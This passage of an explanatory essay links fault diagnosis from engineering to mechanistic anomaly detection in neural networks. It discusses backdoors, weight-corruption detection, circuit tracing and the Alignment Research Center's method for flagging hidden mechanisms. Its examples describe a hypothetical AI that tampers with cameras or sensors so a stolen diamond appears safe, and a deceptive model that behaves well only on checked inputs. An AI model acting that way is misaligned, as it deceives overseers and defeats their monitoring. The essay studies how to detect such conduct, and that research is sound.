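In the circuit of three multipliers and two adders, the unobserved variables are the internal wires $x$, $y$ and $z$. Replacing each with the product that should produce it gives $f=ac+bd$ and $g=bd+ce$. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $bd$ and gives $f-g=ac-ce$. The three residuals are therefore

$$r_1 = f-ac-bd, \quad r_2 = g-bd-ce, \quad r_3 = f-g-ac+ce.$$

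With the inputs used before, $ac$, $bd$ and $ce$ are all 6. The readings $f=10$ and $g=12$ give $r_1=-2$, $r_2=0$ and $r_3=-2$. If we write 1 for a violated relation and 0 for one that holds, the pattern is $(1,0,1)$.

Each relation depends on the components whose equations went into it. Cordier and colleagues set this out in a table, with a 1 wherever a relation involves a component:

| | A1 | A2 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
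|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $r_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a component's fault signature, the pattern of violations that engineers expect when that component is faulty. Each row gives a relation's support, the set of components the relation relies on. The supports of the two violated relations are {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}, the same two conflicts that the logical method found.

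A redundancy relation follows from the equations of the components in its support, so it holds if they are all normal. If it fails, at least one of them must be abnormal, so the support is a conflict. Cordier and colleagues therefore call every support a potential conflict. An engineer can list the potential conflicts before the machine produces any readings, then use the readings to identify the actual conflicts.

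For the correspondence to work in both directions, the engineer needs enough relations. The third relation follows from the first two, so it isn't needed for detection, because any readings that violate it must also violate $r_1=0$ or $r_2=0$. It is needed to locate the fault, because its support doesn't include M2. Without the third relation, the only conflict would be {A1, M1, M2}, and M2 would wrongly reappear as a possible single fault. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet therefore distinguish a set of relations that catches every inconsistency from one that also traces each inconsistency to the right components. The engineer can safely drop a relation that follows from others only if its support contains all of theirs.

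If the set of relations is complete in the stronger sense, the minimal supports of the violated relations are the minimal conflicts. The two traditions then give the same diagnoses, provided they share the same system description, observations and assumptions about how faults manifest. Cordier, Dague and colleagues (2004) prove the equivalence in *Conflicts versus Analytical Redundancy Relations* and give necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

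Each tradition has used this equivalence to borrow from the other. Some researchers in the logical tradition now derive relations in advance, as control engineers do, which suits machines that must be diagnosed quickly. Some control engineers now compute diagnoses from the conflicts behind violated relations. The older control method needs a separate column for every combination of faults, 31 for the five components of this circuit, so engineers usually consider only single faults. Deriving everything afresh from the readings is slower, but when the machine changes, only the component models need updating.

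### Exoneration

On the circuit, however, the two methods give different answers by default. The residual method looks for columns that equal the observed pattern, $(1,0,1)$, and finds two, those for A1 and M1. A combination of faults gets a 1 wherever any of its members has one, so the only combination that matches is {A1, M1}. The residual method therefore returns A1, M1 or both. The logical method also allows {A2, M2}, {M2, M3} and larger sets.

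The difference comes from the 0 in the middle of the pattern. The logical method draws no conclusion from a relation that holds, but the residual method treats such a relation as proof that every component in its support is normal, an assumption called exoneration. Because $r_2=0$, the residual method concludes that A2, M2 and M3 are normal. Control engineers often leave the assumption implicit, but Chow states it when describing a voting scheme: when a component fails, every relation that involves it fails, so any component in a relation that still holds must be working.

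Exoneration assumes that a broken component always produces a wrong output and that faults never cancel. The first assumption fails if M1 is stuck at 6, because the correct output for the present inputs, 2 and 3, is also 6. The second fails for the double fault {M2, M3}, where M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8. Their errors of $-2$ and $+2$ cancel in $g$, so $r_2$ is zero. The residual method then exonerates both broken multipliers and attributes the fault to A1 or M1, which are working correctly.

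Cordier and colleagues make the exoneration assumption explicit by using two symbols in the table. A 1 means that a fault in the component always violates the relation, and an X means that it may or may not. If every 1 is replaced with an X, matching columns gives the same diagnoses as the logical method. An engineer can also mix the two symbols, assuming exoneration only where there is a reason to. The next table compares the two extremes, no Xs and no 1s, for four pairs of readings with the same inputs.

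| Readings | Violated relations | Diagnoses with exoneration | Diagnoses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f=12$, $g=12$ | none | no fault | all 32 sets, including no fault |
| $f=10$, $g=12$ | $r_1$, $r_3$ | {A1}, {M1}, {A1, M1} | 27 sets |
| $f=10$, $g=10$ | $r_1$, $r_2$ | {M2} | 25 sets |
| $f=10$, $g=14$ | all three | 24 sets | the same 24 sets |

In the last row no relation holds, so exoneration clears no components and the methods agree. In the first row the outputs are correct, so the residual method classifies the circuit as healthy by exoneration. The logical method ranks that explanation first because it is the smallest, but does not rule out faults. For example, the multipliers could be producing 8, 4 and 8, and both sums would still be 12.

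Exoneration can considerably reduce the number of possible faults. In Travé-Massuyès and Escobet's analysis of three connected tanks, one pattern of residuals indicates a leak in the first tank if exoneration is assumed. Without that assumption, two blocked pipes are also possible. The assumption can also fail temporarily. Chow describes a system in which a faulty sensor violates one relation immediately and another only a step later. A monitor that acts on the first step could attribute the fault to an actuator, because the second relation still holds and so appears to rule out the sensor.

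In an ordinary machine, it is usually reasonable to assume that faults don't cancel each other out. Double faults are rare, as GDE's ranking of the circuit's diagnoses reflects, and they would also have to match in size to cancel.

Exoneration is less reliable in neural networks. This is an inference, since neither Cordier and colleagues nor Travé-Massuyès and Escobet discuss neural networks. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to make the final output acceptable, and usually doesn't separately train any internal unit toward a particular value. If one part contributes 2 too little, training can fix the output by changing that part or by making another part contribute 2 too much. Two broken multipliers cancel only by coincidence, but training can produce offsetting errors systematically because it corrects the output, where those errors cancel.

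In the two-unit network from the first section, the inputs $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ give the same output because a rise in $h_2$ offsets the fall in $h_1$. A relation involving only the output would hold for both inputs, so exoneration would clear both units. The robber deliberately creates the same kind of cancellation with the fake diamond.

Relations that include activations would help, because a change in $h_2$ cannot hide a change in $h_1$ in a relation that involves $h_1$ but not $h_2$. But in a large network, each activation is computed from a weighted sum of many others, and contributions can cancel inside that sum too. An activation with its usual value is therefore weak evidence that the units feeding it are behaving as usual.

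## What can serve as the system model of a neural network

The weights of a neural network look like an ideal system model. They determine each layer's activations exactly, so every layer supplies a relation between observed quantities, and hence a residual:

$$r_{k+1} = h_{k+1} - \varphi(W_k h_k + b_k).$$

But this residual is zero for every input. The network computed $h_{k+1}$ by evaluating the same expression that we subtract, so apart from rounding, only a hardware error could make the two differ.

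An unusual mechanism does not make them differ either. A planted backdoor is trained into the weights, so when the trigger appears, nothing has broken and every layer still computes what its weights specify. The same is true of a mechanism that nobody planned, such as a check for day 50 that emerged in training.

The definitions of logical diagnosis lead to the same result. If the system description consists of the layer equations and the observations are the activations, the two can never contradict each other. The only minimal diagnosis is therefore the empty set, whether or not there is a robber in the vault.

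Diagnosis requires a description of what the network does when nothing is wrong. The weights can't provide this because they describe what the network does in every case, including when something is wrong. The description must therefore come from another source and be less accurate than the weights. It should predict the activations correctly on trusted data and incorrectly when an unusual mechanism is active.

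Trusted data alone do not determine which description to use. In the two-unit network, $D$ contained $(1,-1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(3,-1)$. All four relations in the table hold on $D$, but they differ on new inputs.

| Relation | $(50,-1)$: usual mechanism, large number | $(3,-2)$: usual mechanism, new second number | $(-1,3)$: new mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| output $= h_1 + h_2$ (the weights) | holds | holds | holds |
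| output $= h_1$ | holds | holds | fails |
| $h_1 \le 3$ | fails | holds | holds |
| $x_2 = -1$ | holds | fails | fails |

The relation "output $= h_1$" is the only one that fails for the new mechanism and nothing else. The last two relations describe the numbers that happened to be in $D$, not how the network used them.

### Debugging a program against its tests

Software has the same difficulty, since a program with a bug still runs exactly as written. Franz Wotawa, Markus Stumptner and Wolfgang Mayer, among others, adapted model-based diagnosis to debugging. The components are the program's statements, and the debugger derives the system model from the program itself, including the bug. The values that contradict this model are the correct outputs that somebody has specified for test cases. This reverses the roles in circuit diagnosis, because the model contains the error and the "observations"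 are what should have happened.

Suppose a programmer writes the arithmetic circuit as five lines, one for each component, but types $x=ab$ instead of $x=ac$ in line 1:

$$1{:}\; x=ab \quad 2{:}\; y=bd \quad 3{:}\; z=ce \quad 4{:}\; f=x+y \quad 5{:}\; g=y+z$$

With the usual inputs, the program gives $f=10$ and $g=12$, while the test requires 12 for both. If lines 1, 2 and 4 were all correct, $f$ would be 10, so these three lines form a conflict. The rest of the diagnosis proceeds as it did for the circuit, with lines in place of components. Line 1 alone is one of the four minimal diagnoses.

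A network's weights could take the place of the program text, but mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has no failed test to start from. In the vault example, the predicted pictures of the diamond are correct because the cameras will show them, so a test of the output would pass.

Even if somebody knows that an output is wrong, debugging would probably not narrow down the fault much. A conflict in a program contains only the lines that a wrong value depends on, but the output of a fully connected network depends on nearly every unit. Changing almost any unit in the last hidden layer by the right amount would correct the output, so the method would return a very long list of single-unit diagnoses.

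An explanation in the Alignment Research Center's sense or statistics of activations on trusted data could supply the missing model of normal behaviour. Researchers have also built clean copies of networks, learned predictors of one layer from another, and interpretable substitutes for networks, any of which could serve as this model.

### A clean copy

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) locates flipped bits in a language model's stored weights using a clean copy of the model. Worn-out hardware, cosmic rays or a deliberate attack can cause these flips, and a single flip in the wrong place can ruin a model.

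Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block reads the hidden state, a running list of activations, and adds its output to it. The two parts of a block are attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP contains the units usually called neurons.

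BitFlipScope runs the clean and the damaged model on the same text and compares their hidden states after each block $\ell$:

$$d_\ell = 1 - \cos\!\left(h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\, h_\ell^{\text{damaged}}\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so $d_\ell$ is a residual and the clean copy is the system model. Numerical imprecision produces small differences even between clean runs, so Karamat and colleagues measure these differences first and set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile. The first block whose $d_\ell$ exceeds the threshold is the first damaged one, and further sharp rises indicate further damage. The program then compares the attention and MLP parts within the suspect block, and finally the stored weights of the part that differs most. For a typical 16-block model, this takes about 17 million weight comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

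Karamat and colleagues tested the method at eight sites, four in a Llama model with 3 billion weights and four in one with 8 billion. At every site, it found the damaged block and the damaged part within it. Restoring the damaged weights from the clean copy brought accuracy back to its original level. However, the researchers chose which bits to flip for maximum effect. In the smaller model, a flip cut accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam from 61% to 3.2%. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the method handles flips that hardly change the output.

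BitFlipScope can also work without a clean copy. It scales each block's contribution by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and adds up how much the model's error on exam questions changes. In all eight tests, the damaged block was far more sensitive than the others. Typically, the error grew when that block was amplified and shrank when it was weakened. Switching off the damaged block's contribution raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%. In this mode, the system model is the assumption that healthy blocks react similarly to scaling. Like a debugger, the procedure needs correct answers to compare with, and a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the exam would not affect the error.

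Comparing the suspect model with a clean copy cannot reveal a mechanism that both share, because the comparison detects only differences between their weights. If training put a backdoor into the weights, every faithful copy also contains it, so the hidden states match on every input and $d_\ell$ stays near zero even when the trigger appears.

An earlier version of the model is more informative if the anomalous mechanism arose later, since the comparison misses any mechanism that the earlier version already had. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a model before and after finetuning (additional training). They apply this to models with deliberately planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and report that neurons help an auditor find what the finetuning added. But finetuning is supposed to change a model, so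 a difference is not necessarily a fault.

### Predicting one layer from another

A residual can also come from a learned relation between two layers. Wang (2026), in *FATE*, applies this to photographs of industrial products, where the task is to spot defects after training only on normal items. The photographs pass through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. It divides an image into patches and computes a list of activations for each patch at each of its 24 blocks, numbered 0 to 23. Eight small networks learn to predict the activations at block 7 or 14 from those at block 1, 21, 22 or 23. If $f_s$ and $f_t$ are a patch's activations at the source and target blocks, and $g_{s\to t}$ is the predictor, the residual is

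$$r_{s\to t} = 1 - \cos\!\left(g_{s\to t}(f_s),\, f_t\right).$$

In effect, this is an analytical redundancy relation that training has found instead of an engineer, and it holds only approximately on normal images.

The weights determine block 7's output exactly from block 1's, so a perfect predictor for that pair would have a residual of zero even on defective products. Wang's predictors are far from perfect because they have only three layers, process one patch at a time and were trained only on normal images. The six predictors that run backwards, from the deepest blocks to block 7 or 14, also lack information. By block 21, the network has lost much of the fine detail, so a predictor can fill in the surface that a normal screw would have but cannot predict a scratch.

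Researchers usually score detectors of this kind by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A random detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. FATE averaged 0.998, 0.994 and 0.943 on three collections of product images. On four product types that Wang examined more closely, the full set of predictors scored 0.990, the backward ones alone 0.987 and the forward ones alone 0.966. Making the predictors predict the deep blocks, which barely respond to defects, lowered the score to 0.939. The choice of source mattered much less, and random sources lowered the score by only 0.003.

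It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the residuals themselves, because FATE also smooths and filters them and gives less weight to the background before scoring an image. For one product, removing only the background weighting lowered the score by 0.037. Wang acknowledges that the control experiment needed to separate the effect of the residuals from that of the processing is still missing.

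FATE also detects unusual products, not unusual mechanisms. The vision network processes a scratched screw with the same weights as an intact one, and quite possibly in the same way. FATE does not isolate anything within the network, since it averages all eight residuals into one score.

The two-unit network shows how the same idea might apply to mechanisms. Suppose a predictor estimates the output from the activations as $\alpha h_1 + \beta h_2$. On $D$, the output always equals $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always zero, so training sets $\alpha=1$ but leaves $\beta$ undetermined. If $\beta=0$, the predictor gives 0 for the input $(-1,3)$ and misses the actual output by 3, while $(50,-1)$ correctly raises no alarm. If $\beta=1$, the predictor has reproduced the network's weights, and the residual is zero for every input. The detector's success therefore depends on $\beta$, about which the trusted data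 contain no information. Penalising large coefficients during training would set $\beta$ to 0, which happens to be the useful value here. In a large network, it is much harder to know how a predictor will respond to activations that never varied in training.

### A substitute with error terms

To understand its language models, Anthropic has built substitutes for parts of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a larger set of units called features. They train the features to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping only about a hundred active at each position in the text, because sparsely active units tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can help reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

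The reconstruction is imperfect. If $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the substitute's version, the error term is

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell.$$

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add these errors back in and copy the attention patterns from the original, so the substitute's activations match the original's exactly. They then draw a graph of how the prompt leads to the output. Each error is a node in the graph that affects other nodes but has no causes of its own.

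The errors are substantial even on ordinary text. Without the corrections, a 10-million-feature substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the test used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In one example graph, features accounted for 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, and errors for the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without ending at an error term.

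Ameisen and colleagues do not propose using the error as an alarm, but it has the form of a residual and in one case behaved like a residual. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers attribute this to the prompt being unlike typical ones. The model correctly refused the request, so an alarm would have flagged an unusual input with an acceptable result. Errors are also common on normal prompts, so an alarm would need a threshold well above zero.

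A small error does not guarantee a normal mechanism either. The substitute copies its attention patterns from the original, so the error terms cover only the MLPs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the answer B came from the B in the list of options, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that choice happened in attention. A backdoor that worked by redirecting attention might therefore not produce a large error.

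The substitute can also compute the right values through a different mechanism than the original network. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the activations in both models and compared the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

A better substitute would not necessarily be a better detector. If its training data include examples of a harmful mechanism, the substitute may learn features for that mechanism, and its error will then be small when the mechanism operates. A substitute meant to model normal behaviour would have to be trained only on trusted data, whereas researchers who want to understand a whole network have good reason to train it on as much data as possible.

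Progress towards complete accounts of networks may also slow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away over the preceding year from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

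Diagnosis does not strictly need what these teams have set aside, because a residual is a number that can signal a discrepancy even if nobody knows what the features behind it mean. But computing the residual still requires a model that fits trusted data closely, and a model that matches only half of the next tokens does not fit closely enough.

### What could count as a component

Detecting an anomaly requires only a residual, but isolating it requires components that can be abnormal independently of each other. In the arithmetic circuit, a broken M1 sends a wrong number to A1, but A1 still adds correctly. We can tell that A1 is not at fault because we check its output against the inputs it actually received. A neuron always passes this test because its activation always follows from its inputs and weights, which is also why the residual at the start was always zero. If we instead check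 whether a neuron's activation is typical of trusted data, one atypical neuron produces atypical activations in later layers, so neurons that merely respond to it look faulty too.

One solution is to treat the assumptions in the model of normal behaviour as components, which de Kleer and Williams define broadly enough to allow this. In the two-unit network, the relation "output $= h_1$" combines a fact about the weights, that the output is $h_1+h_2$, with an assumption about the data, that $h_2$ is zero. Only the assumption can fail, and it does for $(-1,3)$.

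The same assumption holds for other inputs, so its status must be specific to each input, not to the network as a whole. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) describes temporal diagnosis, which could accommodate this. It was designed for parts that fail intermittently, such as routers, and marks a component as abnormal at particular times instead of permanently. Each input to a network could count as a separate time.

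A large network would need a great many assumptions of this kind, and it is not obvious which parts they should describe. Whole MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a block) are probably too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues point out that parts of this size have many unrelated roles on different inputs, so few statements about any one of them will hold on all normal inputs.

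Many researchers have thought neurons unsuitable as well, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Work published in autumn 2026 challenges that view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), finds that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output, and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

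The number of neurons involved is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, in 23 open models, how many neurons must stay active for each token to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. For diagnosis, the total matters rather than the share, because each additional component doubles the number of candidate diagnoses.

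It is easier to write an assumption about a neuron with a single function, but that neuron may still depend on others. Shone and Dunlap also find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If an unusual mechanism involves twenty neurons acting together, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) would handle it badly at its usual settings. With independent failures and a probability of 0.01 each, GDE would initially rate that combination about $10^{40}$ times less likely than no fault. Any one or two neurons that could also explain the observations would rank far above the combination of twenty.

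Learned features might help by grouping neurons that act together into a single component, but the grouping depends on how researchers train the features. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its computation with two kinds of substitute model. With separate features for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. With features that span layers, features at the first layer replaced the chain. If the whole chain behaved abnormally, a method that selects the diagnosis with the fewest components would give a multiple fault in the first substitute and perhaps a single fault in the second, even though the network's computation was the same.

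## Explanations as system models

An explanation in ARC's sense differs from the weights alone because it includes facts about the trusted data, which a new input can violate. ARC plans to find an explanation of why some regularity holds on those data, such as why the model keeps predicting pictures of an undisturbed diamond, and then test whether the explanation covers a new case. A prediction that it does not cover is a discrepancy.

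### Independence until shown otherwise

ARC did not expect anyone to prove that a large network's weights make diamonds look stable, so it looked for a weaker kind of explanation than a proof, which it called a heuristic argument. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, set out the problem of defining such arguments precisely. The basic rule is to treat two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a reason they are related, and then to correct the estimate. A later argument can overturn an earlier one, which cannot happen with valid proofs.

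Xu gave Filan an example with two sensors. Suppose the diamond is in the room in half of the training cases, and a camera and a scale each correctly report whether it is there. If the two reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond 25% of the time. They both do so 50% of the time, so the explanation has to include the diamond as a common cause.

For a network, this reasoning proceeds layer by layer. One starts from the known distribution of the inputs, estimates the means, variances and correlations of the first layer's activations, uses those to estimate the second layer's, and continues to the output. ARC calls the method cumulant propagation, after the statistical quantities it tracks. In the two-unit network, the variance of the output is

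$$\text{Var}(h_1+h_2) = \text{Var}(h_1) + \text{Var}(h_2) + 2\,\text{Cov}(h_1,h_2).$$

On $D$, the first term is 2/3 and the other two are zero, so $h_1$ accounts for all of the variance. In the comments on ARC's essay, Christiano stressed that a heuristic argument has to include which activations are correlated and how those correlations lead to the predictions, not just the claim that the model predicts well.

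*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, contrasts heuristic estimation with ordinary statistics by estimating how many of the numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that 1,000 numbers have been checked, and 520 scored +1 and 480 scored −1. Sampling would extend their average of 0.04 to all billion or so numbers. The heuristic estimate presumes that the unchecked scores average zero and that the checked ones carry no information about them, so its estimate of the overall average moves only from 0 to $40/2^{30}$, about 0.00000004. Not extrapolating matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone has checked.

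### Swapping activations

ARC thought that causal scrubbing might provide a different notion of explanation for the same purpose. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents it as a way to test a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute what. A program swaps activations between inputs in every way that should not matter if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

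In one example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that unit A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, unit B does the same for the second, and unit D combines the two answers. The third number and unit C are supposedly irrelevant. If so, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. A drop in performance after many such swaps means the hypothesis is incomplete, although Redwood Research notes that some wrong hypotheses will pass.

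In the two-unit network, the hypothesis "$h_2$ does not matter" passes on $D$ because every available replacement for $h_2$ is zero. For the input $(-1,3)$, replacing $h_2$ with zero changes the output from 3 to 0, which reveals the new mechanism. However, Redwood Research designed the test to score a hypothesis over a whole dataset, so using it to judge single inputs would be an extension. ARC expected causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments to run into similar difficulties.

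### Leaving out what training did not need

A complete explanation can be too complete. Even carefully chosen training data may contain a little tampering, and the best explanation of those data would then include tampering among the reasons why diamonds appear safe. It would cover the next tampered case too. ARC's procedure therefore looks for parts of the explanation that the training data hardly needed:

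1. Find an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour "the diamond appears safe" on the training data.
2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the probability of tampering or any other bad reason in training.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a selection of some of the mechanisms in $\pi$. Call it "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour in training.
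4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of that prediction. If it fails to cover the prediction, flag the input.

We only need to know that the bad reasons were rare during training, not which ones they are. The honest mechanisms together account for more than $1-\varepsilon$ of the training behaviour, so they form one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. If tampering alone produced the new prediction, that sub-explanation does not cover it, and a thorough search will flag it.

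The calculation is easy if exactly one of several reasons applies in each case. Suppose that in training the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.90), because a guard stops a thief (0.0999), or because somebody has tampered with the camera (0.0001).

| $\varepsilon$ | Plausibly good sets of reasons | Reasons that the procedure flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | all three | none |
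| 0.001 | {no thief, guard}; all three | tampering |
| 0.15 | {no thief}; {no thief, guard}; {no thief, tampering}; all three | guard, tampering |

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a set has to account for at least 0.999 of the behaviour. A set without tampering still accounts for 0.9999, but one without the guard accounts for only 0.9001. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, the absence of thieves is a sufficient explanation by itself, so the procedure flags the guard's work as well as the tampering. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, which is below the probability of tampering, every set must include tampering, so the procedure misses it.

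In this simple case, the search reduces to checking whether a reason's share of the training behaviour is at most $\varepsilon$. Reasons that don't involve tampering can be that rare too. ARC imagines a billion equally important varieties of object permanence and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion. The procedure then cannot distinguish any single variety from tampering. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would help, as long as tampering was rarer still. Alternatively, the AI could choose among plans so that the reasons occur about as often as they did in training.

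The procedure also depends on what counts as a part of an explanation. If a sub-explanation could contain "the guard stops thieves, except tonight", the exception would have almost no effect on how well the explanation fits the training data, and the procedure would flag tonight's case regardless of what happened. ARC wants choosing mechanisms to resemble selecting terms from a sum rather than sorting individual cases into good and bad.

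The two-unit network does have such terms. A sub-explanation that keeps $h_1$ and holds $h_2$ at its training average of zero is plausibly good but does not cover $(-1,3)$, so the procedure flags that input. Every plausibly good sub-explanation keeps $h_1$, so the procedure does not flag $(50,-1)$.

### Compared with minimal diagnoses

Although ARC does not draw this parallel, the mechanisms that a sub-explanation omits play a similar role to the suspected components in a diagnosis. The two are most alike when a new prediction has more than one sufficient reason. If a guard and a locked door would each have stopped a thief, a sub-explanation still predicts that the thief is stopped unless it omits something from both mechanisms. The omitted set is then a hitting set, like the minimal diagnoses in Reiter's theorem, except that the limit is on its share of the training behaviour instead of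 its size.

The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) and ARC's procedure differ in what an omission means. When GDE returns {M1}, a broken M1 would be consistent with the readings. When ARC's procedure omits tampering, this shows only that the training data can be explained almost as well without it, which is no evidence that tampering occurred this time. Diagnosis also starts from a contradiction and looks for the smallest change that removes it. ARC's procedure starts from an acceptable, fully explained output and looks for a change that leaves the output unexplained but barely weakens the explanation of the training data. It can therefore flag a mechanism just for being rare, whereas GDE flags a part only if it could have contributed to a wrong reading.

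Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's essay, worried about a regress in which a second AI would have to inspect the first, and a third the second. Christiano replied that finding an explanation and finding a sub-explanation are both problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Whoever receives a solution therefore does not have to trust the program that found it. This helps more with flagging an input as anomalous than with clearing it, because anyone can check a sub-explanation that fails to cover the input, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no such sub-explanation exists.

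### An honest defence also looks unusual

ARC raised the most serious objection to the procedure. Suppose the training data contain no attempted robberies, and the AI later foils a thief with a defence it has never used before. The diamond then appears safe for a reason that played no part in training, so the procedure may treat the defence the same way as tampering. In the example above, the guard's share of the training behaviour would drop from 0.0999 to zero, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ could separate the guard from the tamperer.

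The commenter Vaniver argued that most important uses of AI would be like this, because a drug for a previously incurable cancer has no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied under ARC's essay that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but may *be healthy* for a new one. Xu similarly told Filan that the aim was for the pixels to show a diamond for the normal reason, and for the diamond to be there for any reason. For example, if the devil staked the diamond on a game of chess, winning would be an acceptable new way to protect it.

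Anomaly detection should therefore apply only to the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to its picture. A single sensor cannot show where that part begins. If there were no thieves in training, "nobody came" and "the diamond is there" were both true before every picture of a safe diamond, and either could be the normal reason for the picture. ARC thought the problem had no solution with only one sensor.

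ARC thought the method could be useful even without a solution. An AI might achieve superhuman results without departing from the usual mechanism. When the worry is that a model will turn against its operators, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine, even though some of the flags will be false alarms.

### Two sensors and their common cause

As a remedy, ARC proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or the AI repels a thief, the diamond is safe, and its safety produces both the picture and the plate's reading. Tampering affects the two sensors through separate causal paths. The diamond's safety is therefore the earliest point that the sensors' causal histories normally share.

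To use this, ARC changes what a sub-explanation must cover. It must account for nearly all of the training cases in which both sensors report a diamond, and for each sensor's report separately on the new input. Within those limits, the search looks for the sub-explanation that accounts for as little of the joint report as possible.

Xu worked through an example with Filan. A robber is coming, which never happened in training, and the AI can flip any of five levers for \$1 each. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on the first sensor and lever 5 the second, whatever happens to the diamond. An AI that minimizes the cost of turning on both sensors will flip levers 4 and 5.

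That plan fails the test because a sub-explanation can account for each report by including lever 4's effect on the first sensor and lever 5's effect on the second, while omitting their joint effect. The omission barely worsens its fit to the training data, where the two sensors almost never gave false reports at the same time. The wall passes the test. A sub-explanation has to include the wall and the safe diamond to account for either report, and it has to include the link from a safe diamond to both reports together to fit the training data.

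Xu admitted that it sounds absurd to explain two reports but not their conjunction. The hope is that heuristic arguments, which track averages and correlations, need not include every logical consequence of what they contain. Filan also pointed out that the AI's goal of turning on both sensors is a common cause of the two reports. Xu answered that an explanation has to describe how the particular action works, and that the action still deals with each sensor separately, but he called this part of the theory confusing. A fake diamond of the right weight seems an even harder case, because one object produces both readings through the usual physical process. ARC expects the real world to supply far more relationships than two sensors do, which might narrow down what the common cause is.

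Control engineers also use extra sensors, though ARC does not make the comparison. An analytical redundancy relation between the camera and the plate would require their readings to agree. Tampering with both sensors would still satisfy that relation, just as three thermometers that drift together leave every residual at zero. ARC's test examines why the sensors agree. Engineers choose the matrix $W$ to remove the unknown temperature from the residual, whereas ARC wants to keep the unknown quantity, the safety of the diamond, and discard other influences on the sensors.

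Both methods rely on simultaneous sensor failures being rare. Engineers need them to be rare in the case they are diagnosing, and an AI that chooses actions for their effect on the sensors would undermine that assumption. ARC's test only needs them to be rare in the training data, which people can partly control, but it is limited to the sensors used in training. If engineers add a sixth camera to five existing ones, Xu expects the AI to ignore the new one until someone provides new trusted data in which all six are right.

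### Carrying out half a plan

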